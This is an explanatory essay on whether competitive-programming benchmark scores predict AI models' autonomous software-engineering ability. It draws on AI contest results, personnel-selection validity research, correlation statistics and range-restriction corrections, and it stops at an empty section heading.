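# Do contest-style coding tasks predict autonomous real-world software capability?

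## Contest tasks, real software work and what prediction means

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve puzzles within a time limit. The organisers specify each puzzle completely, and a grading program checks within seconds whether a solution works. AI researchers use these puzzles to test their models because the tests cost little to run and give unambiguous results. The best AI systems now beat the best human contestants. It is much less clear how well a contest score predicts autonomous software capability, the ability to take an open-ended engineering job from request to usable result without human help.

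### A puzzle and a bug report

A contest-style task is a short, self-contained programming problem with a full specification and automatic grading. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The contestant gets two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, and must find the smallest number of digits to flip in T so that it occurs somewhere inside S. If S is 0001 and T is 101, the answer is 1, because flipping the first digit of T makes it match the last three digits of S. Each string can have up to a million digits. The program may run for up to three seconds and use up to 1,024 megabytes of memory.

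Those limits make the problem hard. The obvious method slides T along S and counts the mismatches at every position. When S has a million digits and T half a million, that takes about 250 billion comparisons, far too many for a simple program to finish in three seconds. A good contestant notices that the mismatch counts have the form of a convolution, a kind of sum of products, so the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, can compute them all together in a tiny fraction of the steps.

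The contestant then submits the program, and the grader runs it on hidden tests, which usually include the largest and most awkward inputs. The grader returns a verdict such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Nobody needs to read the code or use it later. But the verdict is only as reliable as the tests. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier collection of contest problems in which the false-positive rate, from wrong programs that passed, stayed near 50% even after its makers had added over 200 tests per problem.

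Suppose a customer of an accounting software company writes, "Since the update some of our invoices are wrong. Please fix." The message leaves out which invoices are wrong and how. The engineer assigned to it has several hundred thousand lines of code to search, much of it written by people who have left the company. After a day she finds that one part of the program rounds tax on each line of an invoice, while another rounds it once, on the total. Somebody chose each method on purpose. She has to ask the finance department which one the law requires, work out what happens to last year's invoices, and write tests, because none exist for this case. A colleague reviews the change and objects that it will break a partner's import tool. Two years later, someone else has to change the same code and needs to understand why it was written that way.

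The arithmetic in that job is trivial. Most of the work is finding out what the problem is and what would count as solving it, and in the contest the organisers have already done both.

### How the main tests keep score

OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval, an early standard coding test for models, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each of its 164 problems gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published puzzles.

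The usual HumanEval score is pass@k, which *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) explains as the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every test. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, so pass@10 and pass@1 scores are not directly comparable.

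*LiveCodeBench* (2024) tackled the leakage of solutions into training data in another way. It keeps adding new problems so that testers can use ones that appeared after a model's training ended. The current version has over 1,000 problems from three sites, according to *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI. The model writes a Python program for each problem, and its score is the percentage of programs that pass the hidden tests. In September 2026 the top score was 90.52%. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it no longer tests new models on it.

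Codeforces, a website with frequent contests, gives its participants ratings instead of percentages. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, describes the method as an extension of Elo, the chess rating system, to contests with many players. In Elo's standard form, the chance that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points therefore means a 91% chance of finishing ahead. From such probabilities the site works out the place each participant should expect. It then raises or lowers the rating according to the place they actually took, as MikeMirzayanov explained when the ratings began. Problems have ratings on the same scale: a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. Researchers give models a rating by comparing their results with those of human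 participants.

Of the two best-known competitions, one awards points, including for partial solutions, and the other counts solved problems. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school pupils compete individually over two days. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions at the latest one. Organisers split problems into subtasks with different limits, so a correct but slow program still earns some points. University teams at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) get no partial credit. They have five hours and are ranked by problems solved, then by total time, with penalties for wrong submissions, according to AiNews' account of the 2025 finals, *AI Models Achieve Landmark Wins at ICPC*.

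### From no hard problems to all of them

In June 2025 the gap between models and top contestants still looked wide. Zheng and colleagues, a group that included olympiad medallists, collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI and sorted them by rating into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). More than 99.9% of human participants fail to solve the hard ones. The researchers gave twenty models one attempt per problem and no tools, so a model could not run its code before submitting it. None of the models solved a hard problem. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones. Its overall rating of 2116 still put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

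The medallists also reviewed 125 failed submissions by a smaller model, o3-mini, and compared them with failures by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code.

Thirteen months later, an OpenAI system entered the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals as an exhibition contestant. It competed against twelve people with AtCoder ratings from 3019 to 3797, according to AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026). They had seven hours for five problems, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that the system solved all five, including two that no human solved. It scored the maximum 8,300 points, and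 the runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at the two problems worth the most points, and that it solved the first of them only after about three hours. The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model with a small program around it that lets it use more computing power on each problem. He said that six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems.

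Models improved at other contests too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's IOI entry placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, confirmed that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an NVIDIA system outscored the top human on the IOI's problems.

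The 2025 score of zero and the 2026 clean sweep come from different problems under different conditions, and the conditions explain some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts instead of one raised o4-mini-medium's rating from 1793 to 2334, but the extra attempts produced no solutions in the hard tier. More attempts alone would not have won the AtCoder final, so most of the improvement looks real.

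Which skill has improved is a separate question. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had beaten OpenAI's entry in AtCoder's other division the year before, described this division's problems as "extremely thinking-heavy and relatively easy to implement". The invoice job is almost the opposite, since it takes little hard thinking but is difficult to implement.

### Predictor, criterion and correlation

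Psychologists who study hiring have worked on this kind of question for a century. They call the test given to applicants the predictor, and the outcome the employer wants to forecast, such as job performance, the criterion. For AI models, the predictor is a contest score and the criterion is success on real engineering work. The correlation between the two is the validity coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1.

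The usual version is Pearson's correlation, r. For each candidate, take the distance of the test score from the average test score and multiply it by the distance of the outcome from the average outcome. Add up these products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The result is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks (first, second, third) instead of scores, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree. Five invented models show the difference.

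| Model | Contest problems solved | Engineering jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 12% |
| D | 88% | 30% |
| E | 90% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so Spearman's correlation is exactly 1. Pearson's is 0.78 because the relation is far from linear. B and C differ by twenty points on the contest but hardly at all on real software work, while D and E differ by only two points on the contest but score 30% and 50% on real work.

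Correlations are hard to picture, and one formula gives a feel for their size. Suppose that test and criterion both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution (strictly, that they do so jointly). Then the chance that someone in the top half of the test is also in the top half of the criterion is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. When both variables are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the criterion can be written as r times the test score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent luck term. On a plot of test score against luck, people form a round cloud. Those in the top half on both the test and the criterion fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Half of all people are in the top half on the test, so doubling the wedge's share of the circle gives the formula.

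At r = 0, a person who scores in the top half of a test has a 50% chance of performing in the top half on the job. The chance is 61% at r = 0.33 and 68% at r = 0.54, and researchers report correlations of about this size for hiring tests. If an employer picks only from the top half of a test with r = 0.33, 39 of every 100 picks will perform in the bottom half on the job. At r = 0.9, 14 of every 100 still will.

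These percentages are at best a rough guide for AI models, because scores on an ageing benchmark are far from normally distributed. Of the 143 entries on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table, the upper half scored between 80% and 91%, and the lower half scored anywhere from 1% to 80%.

### Ranking and level

If every figure in the last column of the invented table were divided by ten, model E would finish 5% of its engineering jobs instead of 50%, but both correlations would be unchanged. They depend on how the models perform relative to each other, so even a perfect correlation is possible when every model is useless at the job.

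Elo-style ratings have a similar limit. In chess, the expected result depends only on the difference between two players' ratings, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no forecast. A rating of 2116 shows only where a model stands among the people who enter Codeforces contests.

To predict a model's level on the criterion from its score, researchers must measure the criterion on a number of models and fit a line that converts scores into expected outcomes. Even then, if the relation is linear, the typical forecast error is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of outcomes, or 94% of the spread at r = 0.33 and 84% at r = 0.54. A new model that outscores all those measured is harder still to forecast, because the line has to extend beyond the data used to fit it.

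A ranking is often enough for an employer filling one vacancy, but AI developers also need to know how capable a model is. Several have published risk thresholds, levels of capability at which they say stronger safeguards or a halt apply, and some of these concern what a model can do on its own in software and AI research. Knowing that a new model outranks the last one does not help much in deciding whether it has reached a threshold. Contest scores are still tempting evidence because they are so cheap to obtain. Zheng and colleagues recorded a cost of about ten cents per problem for o4-mini-high, so running all 584 of their problems would cost about $61. A developer who reads too much into such a score may restrict a model that cannot complete a whole software job. Developers may also miss growth in that ability if they rely on a benchmark where scores have levelled off at 90%.

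## How well hiring tests predict job performance

Employers were tempted to rely on short tests long before AI developers were. Since the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists have compared people's test scores with their later job performance. Their results, some of which concern programmers, give a rough idea of how well a short test can predict that performance.

### Signs and samples

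In 1968, the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell applied the terms "sign" and "sample" to hiring. A sign is a trait that someone thinks is relevant to the job, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, while a sample is a piece of the job itself or something close to it. If an employer needs a typist, an applicant's finger dexterity is a sign, and a page the applicant types is a sample.

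Predicting performance from a work sample requires few assumptions, because someone who types one page well will probably type the next one well too. An employer who tests dexterity instead must assume that dexterity matters in typing, that the test measures it, and that its effect is large enough to detect despite the other differences between good and bad typists. Researchers can check these assumptions together by correlating dexterity scores with typing speed in a group of typists. The correlation holds for people like those in the group, but it may differ among candidates in whom dexterity relates differently to the other traits a typist needs.

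Many hiring methods fall between the two. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat "tell me about a time when" interview questions as an indirect way of sampling the job. A work sample does this directly by having the candidate perform part of the work. In US Army research in the 1980s, for instance, soldiers repaired a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps they got right.

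Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, point out that work samples cost much more than mental ability tests and suit only applicants who already know the job. An employer choosing trainees therefore has to rely on signs, such as mental ability tests.

### Old and revised estimates

Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. They took their figures from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies of one kind of test. Most of the averages include upward corrections for errors in measuring job performance and for the narrower range of scores among people who already have the job. Sackett and colleagues published revised estimates in 2022, largely because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrower range. The table shows both sets of estimates for how well eight of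 the methods predict overall job performance.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation between settings | Lower 80% credibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
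| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. Biodata are questionnaires about a candidate's past. The version in the 2022 column gives points for answers that correlated with good performance among earlier workers. Intelligence tests measure general mental ability.

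The estimated correlation between mental ability and job performance has since fallen further. Sackett and colleagues' 2023 article gives 0.23, from an early version of a meta-analysis limited to studies from this century. The published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), gives 0.22, based on 153 samples with 40,740 people. The average before any correction was 0.16. One suggested reason for the decline is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where cooperation counts towards performance.

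The estimated validity of work samples fell even more between 1998 and 2022 than that of mental ability tests. The dispute over range corrections cannot explain this drop, because Schmidt and Hunter could not apply such a correction to their work-sample data. The drop presumably comes from newer studies.

Sackett and colleagues take the new ranking as support for samples over signs, since the top methods are all based on the particular job. The case for work samples is thin. Their validity is only 0.02 higher than that of mental ability tests, a far smaller difference than either method shows from one setting to another. The gap grows to 0.11 with the newer figure of 0.22 for mental ability, but that figure comes from jobs in this century, while the one for work samples comes from older research. In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, a reply to the 2023 article, Hough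 and Oswald emphasize how well the attributes a test measures match those that make up job performance. A test can look like the job and still match it badly in this sense. For example, a soldier repairing a radio under observation makes his or her best effort for an hour, while a supervisor's rating also reflects how much effort the soldier makes in an ordinary month.

Combining a work sample with a mental ability test also helps less than it once seemed to. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between the two at 0.38, so each adds information that the other lacks. With their validities, the best weighted combination correlates with job performance at 0.63. With the 2022 validities and the same 0.38 correlation between the tests, the figure is 0.39.

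### What the spread means in a new setting

Researchers before the late 1970s believed that every workplace needed its own validation study, because the same test seemed to predict performance well in one firm and badly in the next. Schmidt and Hunter showed that much of this variation was chance. A typical study had only 40 to 70 employees, and correlations from samples that small vary considerably even when the true correlation is the same. By 1998 they thought the real differences between settings were usually small and might be zero.

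The 2022 estimates again show some variation in validity between settings. The standard deviations in the table measure how large this variation is after allowing for chance. If the true values follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For structured interviews, that is 0.42 ± 1.28 × 0.19, or 0.18 to 0.66. The lower 80% credibility value is the bottom of this range, so about one setting in ten should fall below it. More studies would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they would not narrow the range if interviews really do work better in some settings than in others.

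An employer introducing structured interviews therefore cannot count on a correlation of 0.42. If the firm's true correlation is 0.18, 56 of every 100 people picked from the top half will perform in the top half on the job, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.66, the number would be 73. Work samples have a lower average but a narrower range, 0.21 to 0.45, so a cautious employer might prefer them. Sackett and colleagues recommend comparing methods on the low end of the range as well as the average, and looking for studies from similar jobs.

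They offer several reasons for the spread. One label can cover different tests, and some employers design theirs with more care than others. "Overall performance" may mean output alone in one study and include helpfulness to colleagues in another. How well some methods predict performance may also depend on the job.

A local study still helps, and a simple calculation shows how much weight to give it. Suppose a firm tries out a work sample and gets a correlation of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, which is typical of a small study. Results from other settings suggest a correlation of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Weighting each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty gives the local result 29% of the weight and the general one 71%. The combined estimate is 0.26, so the firm should lower its expectations but has no reason to conclude that the test is useless.

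The calculation assumes that the new setting is of the same general kind as the old ones. The range of 0.21 to 0.45 came from people doing human jobs, so it doesn't cover other kinds of candidates, such as AI systems.

### Aptitude tests for programmers

Employers in the early computer industry relied heavily on signs, such as psychological test scores, to choose programmers. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) describes a 1961 survey in which 96 of 136 firms said they used psychological tests for hiring programmers. They used 29 different tests, only two of which were written for programming. In a survey a year later, 137 organisations used tests to choose programmers, but only three had checked whether the scores predicted anything.

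The most popular test was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, by Walter McNamara and John Hughes. It involved no programming. In its three parts, applicants continued number series, completed analogies between figures, and solved arithmetic problems. A series might be 2, 5, 11, 23, where the next number is 47 because each number is twice the one before plus one. IBM later replaced the test with similar ones, including the Aptitude Test for Programmer Personnel, which it offered to its customers.

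Duvall reviewed four comparisons of these tests with supervisors' or managers' judgements and added a fifth.

| Test | Programmers | Number | Judgement of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Users of IBM 702 and 705 computers | 52 | Technical performance | 0.36 |
| Revised version | Users of IBM 650 and 705 computers | 41 | Overall performance | 0.44 |
| Original | Standard Oil | 161 | Overall performance | 0.31 |
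| Original | Eastman Kodak | 13 | Job performance | 0.61 (ranks) |
| Later version | Tax-processing company | 32 | Overall performance | 0.13 |

The highest correlation, 0.61, comes from the smallest group, the 13 people in the Kodak study, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The same study found a correlation of 0.60 between the programmers' ratings and a test of listening comprehension. The Standard Oil result is much more precise, with a range of roughly 0.16 to 0.44. Correlations with more specific ratings in that study were similar: 0.28 for technical skills, 0.33 for learning ability and 0.37 for imagination and ingenuity.

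The 32 programmers worked for Duvall and had taken the test when they applied for their jobs between 1977 and 1979. Their supervisors rated them in May 1980. Neither the total score nor any of the three subtest scores had a statistically significant correlation with the overall rating, and the correlation for the figure series was slightly negative (−0.14). Months of employment predicted the rating better than the test did, with a correlation of 0.29.

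This null result is weak evidence against the test. If the true correlation had been 0.31, as at Standard Oil, a study of 32 people would have reached significance only about half the time. The company had also considered only applicants who scored at least 51 out of 95, so the weakest were missing from the comparison. Technical ability made up only a fifth of the supervisors' overall rating, the same share as personal and professional skills such as tact and courtesy. Timeliness and accuracy counted for more.

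In 1980, Frank Schmidt, Ilene Gast-Rosenberg and John Hunter published a meta-analysis of tests for programmers. Schmidt and Hunter had earlier argued that conflicting results for the same test came mostly from small samples and other flaws in the studies, and the 1980 paper applied that argument to tests for programmers. If the argument is right, a firm can rely on results from elsewhere instead of running its own study, which would usually be too small to give a reliable answer.

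The five correlations in the table fit that view. They range from 0.13 to 0.61 and average 0.33 when weighted by the number of programmers. Their typical distance from that average is 0.10, and chance alone would produce about 0.12 in groups of these sizes, so the programmer tests could have worked equally well in all five places.

The uncorrected average of 0.33 is also high for a reasoning test, about twice the uncorrected 0.16 for mental ability tests in this century, possibly because programming demands more reasoning than most jobs. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of 0.56 for mental ability in highly complex technical jobs and 0.23 in completely unskilled ones, and the difference may be real even if both figures are too high. But the favourable results date from around 1960, when programmers' work was different, and the two studies of IBM machines were done by the people who wrote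 the test.

In 1967, Howell and colleagues found higher correlations using a different criterion, a simulated piece of programming work. They gave civil servants at the US Public Health Service several aptitude tests and then the simulation. The best weighted combination of test parts correlated at 0.60 with the simulation in a group of 135 people. In a group of 118, the correlation was 0.71 when the combination included a numerical test from the federal entrance examination. These multiple correlations are somewhat too high because researchers choose the weights to fit the people they have just tested.

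A more important reason not to compare 0.71 with Standard Oil's 0.31 is that the simulation was itself a test, which an employer might use to choose among applicants. Howell and colleagues had shown that a sign predicts a sample, but not how well either predicts months of real work. A correlation between two AI benchmarks has the same limitation when the second only stands in for the job.

### Measuring skill with programming tasks

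Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014), in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*, tested developers by having them write programs. They thought companies and researchers relied too much on indirect measures of skill, such as education, years of experience and multiple-choice questions. Over two days, 65 professional developers from eight countries solved 19 Java tasks.

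To turn the results into a measure of skill, they used the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a person with skill θ solves a task of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of skill raises it to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 Elo points, so a Codeforces rating is based on much the same idea of skill.

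The model also lets researchers check whether the tasks measure the same skill. If they do, strong developers should do better than weak ones on every task, and few people should fail the easy tasks while solving the hard ones. A task that breaks this pattern probably measures something else. Bergersen and colleagues found that their test had satisfactory internal properties and that its scores correlated with outside variables as theory predicted.

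That makes it a good measure of skill at programming tasks. Finding out how well it predicts job performance would require tracking how developers perform in their jobs, as Duvall did with a much poorer test.

### Who is hired and who works well

Many technology companies use coding challenges, which are short algorithmic puzzles similar to contest tasks, in their job interviews. Published research on these interviews mostly does not measure how candidates perform once hired. Google's often-repeated finding that contest winners did worse on the job is an exception, but it covers only people Google had hired.

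Wyrich and colleagues (2019), in *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers*, gave three challenges to 32 software engineering students at the University of Stuttgart. The first was to count the pairs of numbers in a list that differ by a given amount. Students had 15 minutes for that challenge and 25 minutes for each of the others. A program that failed any test got no points, and a correct program got more points the more slowly its running time grew with input size.

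Students with better grades did better, with correlations of 0.45 for their current average and 0.56 for their mark in a data structures and algorithms course. (The signs are reversed here because low marks are good in Germany.) Years of programming experience correlated at 0.42, but work experience in software companies at only 0.20. Unexpectedly, more conscientious students, meaning those who tend to be reliable and thorough, did worse, with a correlation of −0.35. In most occupations, conscientiousness goes with better job performance, with a correlation of 0.21 in Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimates.

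That reversal is weak evidence because Wyrich and colleagues tested 29 correlations on at most 32 students, and one or two would appear significant by chance. They could not explain the finding and offered it as a hypothesis for others to test. They suspected that coding challenges are an atypical kind of programming and that doing well in them need not mean doing well in software development, but they had no measure of job performance to check this.

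Contest records correlate with job status. In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) linked the ratings, contest histories and solved problems of 625 Codeforces users to public information about their job status. They sorted the users into four classes, from those who need more practice to those ready for top technology companies. Their best statistical model classified 88.8% of users correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing the largest class, entry-level jobs.

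How much that tells an employer depends on how people get such jobs. If companies choose engineers by contest-like puzzles, people who are good at contests will hold the best jobs even if they are no better at the work. The class of people who need more practice also describes skill more than employment, so contest results may have influenced the label that the model then predicted from them. Akib and colleagues found exceptionally high-rated users in every class. Their data don't cover how well anyone did after being hired.

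*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) also leaves job performance to later work. It describes software that scores applicants' social skills from recorded answers. For product engineering jobs at three companies in India and China, the scores correlated at 0.40, 0.29 and 0.56 with the companies' own hiring decisions or ratings of whether applicants could be hired. Company staff had not seen the scores, so the scores could not have influenced their judgements.

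A hiring test's agreement with interviewers is weak evidence that it predicts job performance. Suppose that a test correlates at 0.56 with an interviewer's judgement, and that the judgement correlates at 0.42 with job performance. If the judgement already captures everything the test measures about performance, the test's correlation with performance is the product of the two, 0.24. Without that assumption, it could mathematically be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.99. At the low end, the test would be measuring traits that impress interviewers but go with worse performance on the job.

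*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) examined 945 interview practice questions from public sources. Of these, 80.5% required knowledge that closely matches routine engineering work or often applies to it, and only 7.7% were rarely relevant or mainly academic. Yet in a survey of 911 engineers and managers, respondents rated the gap between interviews and real work at 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the years since 2023, down from 3.69 for 2018 to 2022 but well above the 1.98 for 2005 to 2010.

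The survey results call for some caution because respondents volunteered, judged periods up to twenty years back, and each gave the same answer to all four questions about the gap within a given period. There is also no record of a second person checking the scores for the practice questions. Even so, the two findings are compatible, since interviewers can ask about relevant things under conditions that have little to do with the job, or ask about far more than one position needs. Romaniuk did not examine whether the questions predict performance. According to *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (2025), candidates adapt to the interview they expect, often studying what will get them through it ahead of what they would need as engineers.

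### Where a contest task belongs

A contest task samples only one stage of autonomous software work and is at best a sign of ability in the rest. The contestant writes a real program that has to run, so for a job that consisted of turning exact specifications into fast, self-contained programs, the task would be as good a work sample as a typing test is for a typist. Some engineers do spend part of their time that way. As a sample of autonomous software work, a contest task falls between the number series of the Programmer Aptitude Test and a repository-level task, such as fixing a reported bug in a real project, and it is closer to the number series.

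Contest-style coding tasks belong with reasoning tests mainly because high scores depend on finding an efficient solution. In the Stuttgart experiment, 28 of the 32 students wrote a correct program for the first challenge, but only two found anything faster than checking every pair. Wyrich and colleagues had deliberately chosen problems that would be hard to solve efficiently but easy to code, and Dębiak described the AtCoder final in almost the same words. Everyone in such a contest can program, so the ranking depends mostly on who finds the right algorithm. That takes far more specialised knowledge than continuing a number series, but both tests measure reasoning, from which someone then infers the ability to do a job.

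Contest tasks are also chosen differently from work samples. To build a work sample, a psychologist starts with a job analysis, a description of what people in the job do and what it takes to do it well, and draws tasks from it. For olympiad problems, Wyrich and colleagues cite advice that a problem should be short and easy to understand, allow several solutions of different difficulty, and be fun. A problem that meets those standards may resemble something an engineer does, but nobody has tried to make the set of problems resemble the job.

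Romaniuk's count gives some support to the objection that most interview questions test knowledge engineers use, although the questions in that collection range well beyond contest puzzles. Like contests, job knowledge tests are not samples of work, but they predict performance better than work samples do, with a validity of 0.40. A contest score could also be a useful predictor. For human engineers, a reasonable guess is a validity between 0.2 and 0.4, since reasoning tests and work samples both fall in that range, but no published study of contest results and later job performance confirms it.

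For AI models, even that guess has little support. The programmer tests worked because people who are good at number series tend to have other abilities a programmer needs, such as reading a vague request, asking a colleague and noticing that a result looks wrong. These abilities go together in people because of how people grow up and learn. A model acquires its abilities differently, so it can be superb at algorithms and much weaker at the rest than a person with the same skill would usually be. A sample would depend less on such links, because it includes more of the job. Anyone who uses a contest score as a sign has to show, with data on models, that contest skill and the other abilities rise together across models, because a century of data on people cannot establish this.

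## How selection distorts a correlation

Employers can observe job performance only in the people they hire, and they do not hire at random. Duvall's programmers, for instance, had all passed a cut-off on the aptitude test. Scores in such a group vary less than they did among all the applicants, which usually lowers their correlation with job performance. Psychologists call this range restriction. Some kinds of selection even make a useful skill correlate negatively with performance.

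### Why a narrow group gives a low correlation

Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with job performance among all applicants. If both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, performance equals 0.50 times the test score plus everything the test doesn't measure. That second part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.50²), or 0.87. A company then hires roughly the top quarter of applicants by test score, and their scores are only half as spread out as those of all applicants.

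A point on the test is still worth half a point of performance, and luck varies as much as it did. But the test's contribution to the differences between people has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.25. The correlation is this contribution divided by the total spread of performance:

0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.87²) = 0.28.

The test still measures what it did before, but the company has turned away the low scorers who would have shown that it works. The correlation falls further as the company becomes more selective. The next table starts from the same correlation of 0.50. Its middle column comes from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the source of the revised validities for hiring tests.

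| Share of applicants hired | Spread of test scores left | Correlation among hires |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The standard correction runs the calculation backwards. Psychologists know it as Thorndike's Case II, after Robert Thorndike, whose 1949 textbook built on work that Karl Pearson had published in 1903. If r is the correlation in the narrow group and U is the full group's standard deviation on the test divided by the narrow group's, the correlation in the full group is

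R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²).

With r = 0.28 and U = 2, the top line is 0.56 and the bottom line is 1.11, which gives back 0.50.

Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches*, name two conditions for using the formula. The relation between test score and performance must be linear, and performance must scatter equally around that line at every score. They matter because the correction extends a line fitted to the hires down to applicants who were not hired. If a test separates hopeless applicants from adequate ones but does not show which are excellent, the correlation among hires may be zero, and the formula will then return zero for any value of U.

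In practice the correction tends to help. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a report for the US Air Force, describes a 1994 check by Held and Foley. They calculated the validity of aptitude scores for a whole group and then for ever smaller selections from it, down to the top 10%. The validity fell steadily, but in every case the corrected figure was closer than the uncorrected one to the whole group's validity.

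The correction cannot make a small study precise. Duvall's study found a correlation of 0.13, but with only 32 programmers, the true correlation among people like the hires could be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.46. If the cut-off had excluded half the applicants (the real share is unknown), the correction would raise the correlation to 0.21 and widen the range to about −0.36 to 0.65.

A group can also vary too much, which Carretta and Ree call range enhancement. This happens, for example, when researchers compare the best and worst performers and leave out the middle. Doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.76, so a correlation across AI models depends heavily on whether the researchers included weak ones.

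### Direct and indirect selection

Case II applies to direct selection, where the employer hires on the test itself. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, point out that this is rare. Selection is usually indirect, meaning that the employer hires on something else related to the test, such as an interview, and a researcher later gives the test to the staff.

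To see its effect, call the test x, job performance y and the basis for hiring z, and write ρ for correlations among all applicants. Let k be the share of the variance in z that selection removes, which is 0.64 when the employer takes the top half and 0.83 when it takes the top tenth. The correlation between test and performance among the hires is then

r = (ρxy − k·ρxz·ρyz) / √((1 − k·ρxz²)(1 − k·ρyz²)).

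If the employer hires on the test, x and z are the same and the formula reduces to Case II.

Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on a structured interview. The interview correlates with job performance at 0.42 and a mental ability test correlates with it at 0.31 (both 2022 validities), while the interview and the test correlate with each other at 0.30 (Schmidt and Hunter's figure). Among the hires, the standard deviation of ability scores falls only from 1 to 0.97, but the scores' correlation with performance falls from 0.31 to 0.25. This happens because applicants with low ability scores needed other strengths to do well in the interview, and some of those strengths also help on the job.

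Applying Case II here, with the 3% loss of spread, would give only 0.26. Le and Schmidt report that using this direct-selection formula on indirect selection typically leaves the estimate substantially too low. Another of Thorndike's formulas, Case III, handles indirect selection correctly, but it requires applicants' scores on z. Most employers don't have those scores because they hire partly on recommendation letters and personal impressions that nobody scored.

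### When the sign reverses

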